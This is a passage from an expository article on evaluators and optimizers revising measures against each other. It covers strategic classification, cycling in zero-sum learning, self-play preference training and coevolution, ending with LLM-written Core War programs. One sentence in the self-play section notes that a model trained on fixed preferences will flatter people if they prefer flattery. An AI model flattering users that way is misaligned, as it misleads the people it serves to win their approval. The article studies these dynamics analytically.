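The last two rows then repeat forever, and every decision from that point on is wrong. By moving, C ends up exactly where B is, so the perceptron subtracts B's features when it accepts C and adds them back when it rejects B. The weights (1, 0.5) would classify all three people correctly, since B could then reach the boundary and the other two could not. A perceptron that also learns a threshold can cycle too, as Ahmadi and colleagues show with another three-person example.

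Their corrected algorithm changes two things. First, it accepts a person only if w·x divided by the length of w is at least α, the furthest that anyone will move. People who move now stop exactly on this raised threshold, so anyone whose features lie elsewhere is showing their true ones. Second, when the algorithm wrongly accepts someone exactly on the threshold, it moves their features back by the full α, against the direction of manipulation, before subtracting them from w. The person may have moved less than α but can't have moved more, so the correction is never too small.

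On the three people above, this algorithm makes one mistake, on A. B then moves to (0.5, −1) and gets in, while C would have to move by 1 and stays put. B is indifferent between moving and staying, and Ahmadi and colleagues assume that people in this position move. If B stays put instead, the algorithm makes two more mistakes. It first wrongly rejects B and changes the weights to (1, −1). C then moves to about (−0.40, −1.10) and is wrongly accepted. The algorithm moves this point back to (−0.75, −0.75) before subtracting it, and the resulting weights, (1.75, −0.25), classify all three correctly.

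To show that the mistakes must end, take a perfect classifier w* for the true features, scaled so that every qualified person scores at least 1 and every unqualified person at most −1. Let R be the largest distance of anyone from the origin. Each mistake raises w·w* by at least 1 and the squared length of w by at most (R + α)². After M mistakes, w·w* is therefore at least M, while the length of w is at most (R + α)√M. Since w·w* cannot exceed the product of the two lengths,

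M ≤ (R + α)² · |w*|²

For A, B and C, this allows at most 44 mistakes. The ordinary perceptron's bound, for people who never manipulate, is 21.

The basic algorithm requires α as an input. Ahmadi and colleagues also give one version that learns α and another that works when people's limits differ, as long as the differences are at most a quarter of the gap between the groups. When no classifier separates the groups perfectly, their algorithm can fail, and they leave that case open.

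*Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) extends the method to more ways of measuring the cost of a change. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) adapts it to active learning, in which the algorithm asks for the true labels of only the people it selects. This version relies on the fact that people the classifier rejects have not manipulated their features, because a change that does not lead to acceptance would waste their effort.

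### Refitting relies too heavily on data that people can manipulate

The corrected perceptron works because everyone can move about equally far. If some people are much better at gaming than others, a high score may reflect quality or skill at gaming, and no fixed correction separates the two. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies how much weight a decision-maker should put on the score in that case.

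In their model, each person has a natural score η, which the decision-maker wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. If the rule puts weight β on the observed score, people raise that score in proportion to β, so that it becomes

x = η + mβγ

where m is how easy the score is to manipulate in general. Suppose that η and γ are unrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that m = 1. A decision-maker who refits the rule to data produced under weight β then gets a new weight of 1/(1 + β²). Starting from 0, the weights run 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73, 0.65 and approach 0.68.

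After people respond to a rule, its average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term comes from underusing real differences in η, and the second from gaming.

| Weight β | Weight after refitting | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the score) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (fitted before anyone games) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| 0.59 (best commitment) | 0.74 | 0.289 |

At the fixed point, the rule fits the current data as well as possible, so lowering the weight slightly barely worsens the fit. But lowering the weight also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative, and for small changes this gain is larger than the loss of fit. Frankel and Kartik prove more generally that the best weight to commit to is below every positive fixed point.

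A weight of 0.59 is hard to stick to because, in the data collected under it, a weight of 0.74 appears to predict better. A decision-maker who responds by going back to refitting ends up at 0.68 again.

Commitment reduces the error by only about 9% here, but it matters much more when gaming is stronger. With m = 3, the refitted weight is 1/(1 + 9β²). Starting from 0, the weights go to 1, 0.1, 0.92 and 0.12, and eventually alternate between about 0.87 and 0.13. At 0.87 the error is 5.2, more than five times the error from ignoring the score. Committing to a weight of one third gives an error of 0.56. In this example, refitting converges when m is at most 2 and cycles when m is higher.

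Frankel and Kartik assume that the decision-maker doesn't value gaming ability. A college might value it if skill at preparing for a test also helps students in later courses, and the result can then reverse. Their measure of error also leaves out what people spend on gaming.

Competition is another obstacle to commitment. A single bank that puts too little weight on credit data is at a disadvantage to its rivals, so a competitive market would tend towards the fixed point. Frankel and Kartik suggest that lower weights might then require government intervention. In models with many features, the best committed rule can also be computationally hard to find, as the previous section explained.

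### Measuring manipulation costs in Kenya

To choose a rule in advance, a decision-maker must know how easily people can change each feature. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Lenders there use phone records to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers have learned which behaviour raises their borrowing limits.

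The participants were adults in Nairobi who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, describe the design in detail. Each week, the app randomly assigned every participant a challenge:

- In control weeks, participants received a flat 50 Kenyan shillings and had no reason to change their behaviour.
- Simple challenges paid for a single behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text message sent after 6 p.m. The response showed how costly that behaviour was to change.
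- Complex challenges paid up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if the app guessed from a participant's phone use that they had, say, a high income.

In the complex challenges, the researchers randomly varied the scoring rule and what participants knew about it. Some participants knew only what the app was trying to guess. Others saw the formula in plain language and could move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn. The rule was either an ordinary prediction rule or a robust one, which minimises the error expected after people respond and so puts less weight on behaviour that is easy to change.

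Texts were easier to manipulate than calls. According to the 2026 estimates, the same payment per action would change the number of texts sent about 14 times as much as the number of calls made. Complex behaviour was harder to change than simple behaviour. For instance, participants found it easier to change the average length of their calls than the variation in length.

When participants could see the formula, the predictive performance of the ordinary rules fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for the robust rules. The benefit of a robust rule depends on what it predicts. For income, the 2026 model of participants' behaviour predicts that revealing the formula raises the ordinary rule's typical error from $3.57 to $3.88, and the robust rule's from $3.58 to $3.59. For intelligence, the ordinary rule's error rises only from $4.97 to $4.99, so a robust rule can prevent little. These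 dollar figures are predictions for slightly updated rules, not errors measured in the field.

The experiment tested rules chosen in advance and did not repeatedly revise them in response to participants. Participants also had only a week to respond to each challenge, while real borrowers have months and can share what they learn.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated repeated revision, with numbers they chose to show how standard methods can fail. The most informative of three behaviours was also the easiest to change. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 before people responded to it and 3,961 afterwards. Refitting on all the data collected so far reduced the error to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4, and to 1.96 after a thousand refits. Refitting on only the latest round never settled, and the weight on the most easily changed behaviour alternated between high and low, much like the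 weights in Frankel and Kartik's model when m is 3.

The robust rule had an error of 1.94 from the start. On the original data, before anyone responded, its error was 9.2, so a lender comparing the two rules on past records would have chosen the ordinary one.

The cost estimates did not have to be exact. When the researchers doubled the costs of changing each behaviour and ignored the links between behaviours, the robust rule's error rose to 10.8. Two ordinary refits then reduced it to 2.5, which was lower than the error after three refits starting from the ordinary regression.

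## Zero-sum learning: why strategies can circle an equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. A spam filter and a spammer come close to this, since every spam message that gets through is a success for the spammer and a failure for the filter. Decades of research on learning in such games show that two sides can keep revising their strategies forever without settling, however small and careful each revision is.

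### Matching pennies

Suppose that in each round an evaluator can check for one of two kinds of gaming, A or B, and an optimizer attempts one of them. If the check matches the attempt, the evaluator wins 1 and the optimizer loses 1. Otherwise the payoffs are reversed. Game theorists call this matching pennies.

If the two sides take turns best responding, they cycle. The evaluator checks for A, the optimizer switches to B, the evaluator checks for B, and the optimizer goes back to A. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose between A and B at random with equal probability. Even a process that settles at this equilibrium catches only half of all gaming attempts, which is the most the evaluator can guarantee.

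Real learners often adjust gradually instead of switching outright. Let x be the probability that the optimizer attempts A minus the probability that it attempts B, and let y be the same difference for the evaluator's checks. Both lie between −1 and 1, the equilibrium is at x = y = 0, and the evaluator's expected gain per round is xy. The evaluator wants to raise xy and the optimizer wants to lower it. If both take a step of size η in the direction that helps them against the other's present strategy, the rule is

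x(t+1) = x(t) − η·y(t)
y(t+1) = y(t) + η·x(t)

The new squared distance from the equilibrium is (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)². The terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, which leaves (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, the distance grows by about half a percent per step and by a factor of about 1.64 over 100 steps. The strategies circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps as they move away from it, so they follow an outward spiral.

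Smaller steps can prevent overshooting, but they only slow this spiral, because the two sides always move at right angles to the direction to the equilibrium. If they cover the same ground in 1,000 steps of 0.01, their distance from the equilibrium still grows by 5%. In matching pennies, the spiral stops only when it reaches the limits of −1 and 1. The same happens with multiplicative weights, a standard learning method that multiplies each option's probability by a factor that depends on its payoff. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) notes that in zero-sum games this method diverges to the boundary, where some options have almost no probability.

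In practice, evaluators and optimizers usually take turns. If the evaluator responds to the optimizer's new x instead of the old one, x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so the spiral becomes a closed loop. At η = 0.1, strategies that start at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium stay between 0.98 and 1.03 from it. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate in Smooth Convex-Concave Saddle Point* (Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues, 2020) cites several analyses of alternating updates that also find that play cycles forever within a bounded region without converging.

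### Why the cycle is so persistent

Methods other than gradient steps can cycle too. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a large family of methods called "follow the regularized leader" in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*. Each player keeps a running total of what every option would have earned, then chooses the mixture of options with the highest total after subtracting a penalty, which usually favours even mixtures. Without the penalty, the player would jump to whichever option was ahead. One choice of penalty gives multiplicative weights. The analysis treats time as continuous to remove the effect of step size.

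Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that if a two-player zero-sum game has an interior equilibrium, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. An equilibrium is interior if both players use every option with positive probability, as in matching pennies. The theorem holds even if the players use different penalties.

The proof relies on a conserved quantity, G. Each player's contribution to G is the highest penalised total of any mixture, minus the unpenalised total of the player's equilibrium mixture. This contribution changes at a rate equal to the player's current payoff minus what the equilibrium mixture would earn against the opponent's current strategy. If the equilibrium is interior, that mixture earns the same against every opposing strategy. In a zero-sum game, the four terms for the two players therefore cancel, and G stays constant.

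For multiplicative weights in matching pennies, this means the product p(1 − p)·q(1 − q) never changes, where p is the probability that the evaluator checks for A and q is the probability that the optimizer attempts it. If p starts at 0.8 and q at 0.5, the product is 0.04. It would be 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so the players can never reach the equilibrium. Whenever p passes through 0.5, q is either 0.2 or 0.8.

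A constant G keeps the players away from the equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that they return to where they started. Mertikopoulos and colleagues explain the return by showing that learning preserves volume. If many pairs of players start from slightly different running totals, the region they occupy may change shape but never shrinks, whereas a contraction would shrink it towards a single point. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that almost every path in a volume-preserving system returns near its start, as long as the paths stay bounded.

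If the game has no interior equilibrium, the players eventually abandon the options that appear in no equilibrium and keep cycling among the rest. They settle only if the game has exactly one equilibrium and neither player randomises in it. An evaluator might therefore see some kinds of gaming disappear permanently while others recur.

### The average and the measure in use today

Even when strategies cycle, their average can approach the equilibrium. In the gradient example, each step changes x by −ηy, so the average of y over T rounds is

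(x(0) − x(T)) / (ηT)

If the players take turns, x stays bounded and this average shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with η = 0.1, the average of y after 1,000 rounds is at most 0.02, although the players are still about as far from the equilibrium as when they began. If both move at once and nothing limits x, x(T) grows exponentially and the average also diverges.

The general argument uses regret, the amount by which a player's total payoff falls short of what the best fixed option would have earned over the same rounds. The usual measure of distance from equilibrium is the duality gap, the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best response to the other's strategy. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, show that the duality gap of the average strategies equals the sum of the two regrets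 divided by T, the number of rounds. This holds because the best response to an opponent's average strategy earns what the best fixed option would have earned per round. Subtracting each player's actual earnings per round gives that player's average regret, and in a zero-sum game the two players' actual earnings sum to zero. Many learning methods keep regret growing more slowly than T, so the duality gap of the average strategies goes to zero as T grows.

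The average over past rounds is of limited use to someone who needs a measure today. An evaluator may have checked for A in half of all past rounds but now check for it 80% of the time. An optimizer who attempts B then wins 0.6 per round on average. The evaluator can use the average by choosing each new check at random with the historical frequencies, which works for a surprise inspection but not for a rule that has to name one test in advance.

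The average can also miss the equilibrium if the payoffs change. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, study games whose payoffs vary periodically while the equilibrium stays the same. Play still returns near its start infinitely often, but the average strategies need not converge to the equilibrium. For example, if the evaluator's gain alternates between xy and −xy, with one unit of continuous time for each, players who start at x = 1 and y = 0 go part of the way round the circle and then back along the same arc. Their average is about (0.84, 0.46), while the equilibrium is (0, 0). In two-player games, the average payoffs still converge to the average of the equilibrium payoffs.

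### Three ways to stop the cycling

Each of the main remedies changes the learning rule so that play moves inward as well as round.

A player taking an optimistic step assumes that the opponent's next move will resemble the last one. In the example, the optimizer replaces y(t) with 2y(t) − y(t−1), and the evaluator does the same with x.

In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, find their next update direction from there, then apply it to their original position. The optimizer's new value is x − η(y + ηx), and the evaluator's is y + η(x − ηy). The extra terms, −η²x and −η²y, pull both players towards zero.

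| Rule (η = 0.1, initial distance 1) | Distance multiplied per step by | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both move at once | 1.005 | 1.64 |
| Players take turns | about 1 on average | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Optimistic | 0.995 | 0.61 |
| Extragradient | 0.995 | 0.61 |

The remaining remedy is to pull each player towards a fixed reference strategy. Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, take the idea from evolutionary biology, where mutation keeps every type in a population. They prove that, with a pull of strength μ, the continuous-time version of one such method converges exponentially fast to a point where the duality gap is at most 2μ.

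That point is usually not the equilibrium. In the gradient example with μ = 0.2 and a reference of (1, 0), play settles at about (0.04, 0.19), roughly 0.2 from the equilibrium. If both players then adopt this point as their new reference and repeat the process, the distance shrinks by the same factor each time, from 1 to 0.196, 0.038 and 0.0075. Updating the reference this way is a contraction, even though the original learning rule was not. Abe and colleagues similarly copy the current strategy into the reference at regular intervals. In their simulations, this method converged even when each player saw only the payoff of the option it had just used, while the ordinary and optimistic versions failed to converge.

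The pull has to be strong enough for the step size. At η = 0.1, the example still spirals outward if μ is below about 0.05. The evaluator can also apply the pull without the optimizer's cooperation. If only the evaluator's steps include it, the spiral in this game still dies out as long as μ is larger than η.

### How quickly the latest round improves

Convergence of the last iterate is often slower than convergence of the average. The table gives the rate at which the gap shrinks over T rounds in two-player zero-sum games, assuming suitable step sizes:

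| Method | Average | Last iterate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps, multiplicative weights | 1/√T | does not converge in general |
| Extragradient, optimistic gradient | 1/T | 1/√T |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | 1/T | converges, but at no rate that holds for every game |

A method with a rate of 1/T takes ten times as many rounds to reduce the gap to a tenth of its size, and one with a rate of 1/√T takes a hundred times as many.

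For extragradient, Golowich and colleagues prove the 1/√T rate and show that no method that repeats the same fixed update can improve on it. This rate is slower than the half a percent per step by which the distance shrank in the example above because it has to cover all games, including those with small payoffs. If the evaluator's gain is 0.1xy instead of xy, extragradient at η = 0.1 needs 10,000 steps to bring the distance down to 0.61. For any number of steps, some game has payoffs so small that the players have only just begun to converge. Small payoffs also mean that the remaining distance adds less to the gap, which is why the gap still shrinks as 1/√T.

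Optimistic multiplicative weights has no such guarantee. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, prove this with a game that has only two options per player. In terms of checks and tricks, the evaluator's losses with δ = 0.01 are:

| | Trick 1 | Trick 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Special check | 0 | 1 |

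At the equilibrium, the evaluator uses the routine check 99% of the time, and the optimizer divides its attempts almost equally between the tricks. Learning from an even start goes as follows:

- The optimizer moves towards trick 2, which beats the special check, and the evaluator moves towards the routine check.
- Once the evaluator uses the routine check more than 99% of the time, trick 1 becomes slightly better for the optimizer, but by at most 0.01 per round. The optimizer therefore takes on the order of 1/δ rounds to move back. Throughout this time the routine check does better than the special one, and its lead in the evaluator's running totals keeps growing.
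- When the optimizer reaches its equilibrium mixture, the evaluator is still almost certain to use the routine check. It needs on the order of 1/δ further rounds to work off the lead, and meanwhile the optimizer goes well past the equilibrium towards trick 1.

After at least on the order of 1/δ rounds, the gap is therefore still above a positive constant independent of δ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, no single convergence rate holds for every game. The players do eventually converge, through smaller and smaller cycles.

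Cai and colleagues attribute the delay to a lack of "forgetfulness". Optimistic gradient steps adjust the current strategy instead of a running total. Once the evaluator always uses the routine check, more evidence for it changes nothing, so no lead builds up. In their simulation with δ = 0.01, this method converged quickly. They suspect that smaller steps would not help the methods with a long memory, and in their tests smaller steps made the cycles smaller but slower. A short memory can help, as it did when the bank retrained on its last two datasets, but a running total gives the distant past as much weight as the present.

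The slowdown is worst when some option has a very low equilibrium probability. For games with a unique interior equilibrium, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the exponential rate of convergence is proportional to about e^(−1/p), where p is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Ignoring other constants, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 makes convergence roughly 3,000 times slower. A check that the evaluator should use only occasionally therefore takes much longer to learn than one it should use half the time.

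An evaluator could stop in a good round instead of waiting for the process to converge. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) proves that in games with two options each, the gap of the best of the first T rounds shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/6). Lazarsfeld and colleagues improve this to about T^(−1/2). But there is no such guarantee, for any power of T, on the expected gap of a round chosen at random, so the evaluator has to be able to recognise a good round, which may require knowing the payoffs of the whole game.

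In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by having both players play, in each round, the average of everything their learning method has recommended so far. The method requires the payoffs each option would have earned against the opponent's latest recommendation, but the opponent played the average instead. Because payoffs are linear, a player can calculate the missing payoffs in round t by multiplying the current payoffs by t and subtracting the sum of those calculated for earlier rounds. With optimistic multiplicative weights, two options each and payoffs between 0 and 1, neither player can gain more than about 2.8/T by deviating after T rounds, which is under 0.003 after 1,000 rounds.

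This requires both players to use the procedure, and an optimizer has no particular reason to do so. It also assumes that players learn how every option would have performed, but an evaluator usually sees only the result of the check it used. For that case, Cai and colleagues prove a rate of about T^(−1/5), so reducing the gap to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many rounds.

### Training language models by self-play

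Developers often train language models on human comparisons of pairs of answers. The usual approach gives each answer a single score, which cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. A model that always gives A then loses to one that always gives C. A model that gives A, B and C with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60% wins at least half of its comparisons against any other model. This mixture is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two models compete for people's preference.

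Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) point out in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that using the average iterate instead of the last would mean storing and running every past version of a large model. Their method combines extragradient with a pull of strength β towards a reference model. They prove that, in the game that includes this pull, each update multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about 1 − ηβ. At ηβ = 0.01, the distance halves roughly every 69 updates.

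Zhou and colleagues prove that the final model from their method reaches a gap of ε in the original game after on the order of 1/ε updates. Online mirror descent, an older method, takes on the order of 1/ε², and its guarantee covers only the average of its successive models. For a gap of 0.01, their method would take about 100 updates and online mirror descent about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proofs assume a separate parameter for every possible answer, which no real language model has. When the researchers trained actual language models for the same number of epochs with each method, theirs did better than the baselines in pairwise comparisons.

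Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse models whose answers share parameters, which is closer to real training. They prove that simple self-play converges if the pull towards the reference model is strong enough, under regularity conditions that neural networks may not meet. Adding a second pull, towards a recent version of the model, removes the need for a strong pull towards the reference, much like moving the reference in the gradient example. Their practical version uses a moving average of the model's past parameters, so it stores one extra model instead of every past version.

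In both papers, the two players are copies of the same model and the preferences stay fixed. Self-play therefore finds the model that does best on the measure without revising the measure itself, so if people prefer flattering answers, the equilibrium model will flatter them.

### When the two sides share some interests

Revising measures is usually not zero-sum. Doctors and the government disagreed about appointment targets, but presumably both wanted patients to be seen. How much this matters depends on which goals the two sides share.

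Strategies can circle even when the players' stakes differ. In the gradient example, if the optimizer loses only 0.2 when the evaluator catches it, while the evaluator still gains 1, the strategies circle more slowly but do not settle. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that recurrence holds for all strictly competitive games with an interior equilibrium. In such games, whatever is better for one player is worse for the other, even if the amounts differ.

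The cycle can stop if each side loses something by going to extremes. The optimizer may lose more and more by relying on a single trick, and the evaluator may damage its other work by checking for only one kind of gaming. If these losses are ½cx² and ½cy², they act on the steps like a pull towards (0, 0). At η = 0.1, the spiral dies out when c is above about 0.05, even with the same learning method.

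If both sides gain from a match, the equilibrium in the middle is unstable in a different way. For example, an exam board and a school may both do better when the exam covers what the school teaches. Let x and y be their leanings towards syllabus A over B, and let both gain xy. At η = 0.1, each round increases the size of x + y by 10% and shrinks the difference between x and y by 10%. Both end up on A if x + y starts positive and on B if it starts negative, regardless of which syllabus is better for the students.

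Shared interests don't guarantee quick convergence either. Cai and colleagues cite a result for potential games, in which a single function records every player's gain from changing strategy. In these games, a method that best responds to the opponent's whole history can need exponentially more time to converge as the number of options grows.

Averages also become less informative outside zero-sum games, because the argument for them requires one player's gains to equal the other's losses. Without that condition, low regret guarantees only that average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are patterns of joint play in which no player would have done better by committing to one fixed option. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a proof that such a pattern can consist entirely of strictly dominated options, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other player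 does.

Finally, the order of moves starts to matter. In a zero-sum game in which players can randomise, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that committing first to the best mixture of strategies gives the same payoff as responding second, so an evaluator gains nothing by leading. In the regression example of the previous section, by contrast, both the bank and the applicants did better when the applicants led. Both sides can benefit from a change in who leads only if their interests partly coincide.

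## Evolving tests and solvers together: Core War and archives of past opponents

In matching pennies, both sides know their two options from the start. In practice, evaluators have to invent new tests, and optimizers new ways to pass them. Coevolution automates both tasks. A computer keeps one population of solvers and one of tests, and scores each against the other. It then copies the high scorers with small random changes and repeats. Tests score well when solvers fail them, so each generation of tests revises the measure that the solvers face.

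Daniel Hillis used this method in 1990 to design sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. He evolved lists that the networks failed to sort, and tested the networks on those instead of on random lists. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) reports that this improved the results significantly, but that researchers soon found several ways coevolution can go wrong.

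### Winning every round without improving

Suppose every member of a population plays rock. A mutant that plays paper beats them all and takes over, then scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each new type beats the one before it, but after three replacements the population plays rock again. *Experimental Evolution*, an article in the journal eLife, uses this example to explain a biological result by Buskirk and colleagues, who were the first to show such circular replacement within a single evolving lineage.

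Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, call the underlying property intransitive superiority, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet C may beat A. They distinguish a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external metric. In the example, every newcomer's perceived performance is a string of wins, while its record against all three options stays at one win, one draw and one loss.

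Cycling often involves forgetting. Ficici and Pollack's *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution* defines forgetting as the loss of a trait that the population later needs again. For example, a spam filter might drop its defence against an old trick because no current spammer uses it, then need that defence when the trick returns.

Disengagement is a different failure, in which one side gets so far ahead that scores no longer distinguish between members of the same population. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge demonstrate it with strings of 100 zeros and ones, where the string with more ones wins. Two populations of 25 strings start with all zeros. When mutations are equally likely to write a one or a zero, competition drives the strings in both populations to 100 ones. The researchers then favour one side by making its mutations write a one 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the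 other. Once every string on the favoured side beats every string on the other, all members of a population have the same score, so selection has no effect. Mutation alone then moves the strings towards 75 ones on the favoured side and 25 on the other.

One remedy is to stop rewarding tests that nobody can pass. In a method called reduced virulence, a test that defeats a share x of the solvers receives a score of

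2x/v − x²/v²

where v is between 0.5 and 1. At v = 1, a test always gains by defeating more solvers. At v = 0.5, the score becomes 4x(1 − x), which is highest for a test that half the solvers fail and zero for one that they all fail.

### Splitting a game into a transitive and a cyclic part

Training against the latest opponent works if a player that beats the latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this condition holds in transitive games, where a single strength rating decides every match, but can fail completely in cyclic games, where every player's average result against the whole population is zero. According to *A-PSRO* (2023), most real games have both a transitive and a cyclic part.

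*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the idea to training language models on human preferences and gives a formula for separating the two parts. Each player's rating is its average margin against the population. The transitive part of a match is the difference between the two players' ratings, and the cyclic part is whatever remains. The paper proves that this split is unique when every strategy in the population has equal weight.

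For example, let A beat B by 4, B beat C by 4, and C beat A by 1. If each player also counts a draw against itself, the ratings are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

| Match | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B against C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C against A | 1 | −2 | 3 |

A process that replaces the current champion with any player that beats it moves from A to C, then to B, then back to A. The first step replaces the highest-rated player with the lowest-rated one, because C beats A. If the cyclic part were 1 instead of 3, A would beat both of the others and the process would stop there. Whether a game cycles therefore depends on the size of the cyclic part relative to the differences in strength.

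The ratings also depend on the mix of players in the population. With three copies of C instead of one, A's rating falls to 0.2 and B's rises to 1.6, so B becomes the highest-rated player although no match result has changed.

### The hall of fame

If a population cycles because it faces only its latest opponents, one remedy is to keep the old ones. *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (Rosin and Belew, 1997) introduced the hall of fame, an archive of the best individuals from earlier generations, and tested it on Nim and three-dimensional noughts and crosses. New individuals play against the archive as well as their contemporaries. In the example above, once A, B and C are all in the archive, A has the best average against it, so the process no longer moves on to C.

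If each generation's solver plays every past champion, the solver in generation 1,000 needs 1,000 matches, and all the solvers up to that point need about 500,000 in total. They would need only 1,000 in total if each played just the latest champion. Playing a random sample of the archive takes fewer matches than playing all of it, but the newest opponents make up a smaller share of the archive as it grows.

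In *Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon call this "ossification" and describe an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano that shows the harm it can do. Individuals that evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors. But in the more complex settings, those that evolved without one won more often when the two groups competed. Miconi and Channon conclude that there are three kinds of progress: local (doing better against current opponents), historical (against past opponents) and global (against all possible opponents). An archive encourages historical progress, but its contents depend on the history of one run. If that run happened to produce many opponents like C, the archive favours B.

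### An archive that guarantees progress

A hall of fame keeps opponents because they won, although a weaker opponent may reveal more differences between solvers. *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (de Jong, 2004) instead selects tests for the differences they reveal. One solver dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. The archive keeps all solvers that no other solver dominates. It adds a new test only if the test is needed to show that a new solver is useful, and it never removes a test.

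De Jong proves that this archive makes monotonic progress, meaning two things:

- If one solver in the archive can pass a given set of tests, then at every later time some solver in the archive can pass that whole set.
- Every update adds a solver that passes some set of tests which no single solver in the archive could pass before.

The first property holds because a solver leaves the archive only when another solver dominates it. The archive keeps all the old tests, so the replacement must pass every old test that the departing solver passed. If the archive deleted test 1, a newcomer that passes only test 2 would appear to dominate a solver that passes only test 1. The newcomer would replace that solver, and the ability to pass test 1 would be lost.

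The proof assumes that each test gives a fixed pass or fail. Progress also depends on the search continuing to find better solvers and informative tests. If there are finitely many possible solvers and tests, and the search has some chance of producing each of them, the archive eventually contains the best possible set. This could take an extremely long time, since there are about 10^30 strings of even 100 zeros and ones.

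De Jong tested the archive on a problem in which solvers and tests are lists of three numbers. Each test checks a solver only at the position where the test's own number is highest, and mutations lower numbers more often than they raise them. With the archive, the solvers improved steadily over 10,000 generations, as measured by the lowest of their three numbers. Without it, the solvers quickly got worse. The archive of solvers stayed small, but the archive of tests kept growing. De Jong proves that keeping any fixed number of layers of solvers, along with the tests that separate them, cannot guarantee progress. A later version that keeps a fixed number of layers nevertheless made sustained progress on the same problem with small, stable archives.

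The guarantee covers performance on the tests, which may not reflect the goal. If a faulty test enters the archive, it stays forever, and so does the ability to pass it. The guarantee also applies to the solvers as a group, so the archive may contain many specialists but no solver that does well on all the tests.

### Core War

Core War, a programming game from 1984, is a much richer setting. Programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. Some scatter instructions that stop any program that runs them, some copy themselves throughout memory, and others search for an enemy before attacking. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting just to keep up with their rivals.

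At each moment of a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed reward. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, the survivor scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. Within each round, the search sorts warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best one of each type. A search that kept only the single best warrior gave worse results, especially in later rounds.

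In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 fixed opponents written by people. Of these, 283 lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% of the human-written warriors, so most were specialists adapted to their training opponent.

The main experiment started 96 runs, each from a different human-written warrior. In every round, the search evolved a new champion against those of the previous K rounds, where K ranged from 1 to 10. Kumar and colleagues counted cycles, sets of three champions in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. They also measured generality, the share of 317 human-written warriors that an evolved warrior beat or drew with.

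With K = 10, there were 77% fewer cycles than with K = 1. This is partly by design, since a cycle requires an earlier champion to beat a later one, and the search with K = 10 directly selects against this. In Miconi and Channon's terms, the fall in cycles is historical progress.

The rise in generality is better evidence of global progress, because the evolved warriors did not train against the human warriors used to measure generality. Generality rose over the rounds at every K, even K = 1, where cycles were common. Champions can therefore beat each other in cycles while their average strength rises, as in a game with both a transitive and a cyclic part. One evolved warrior beat 80% of the human ones.

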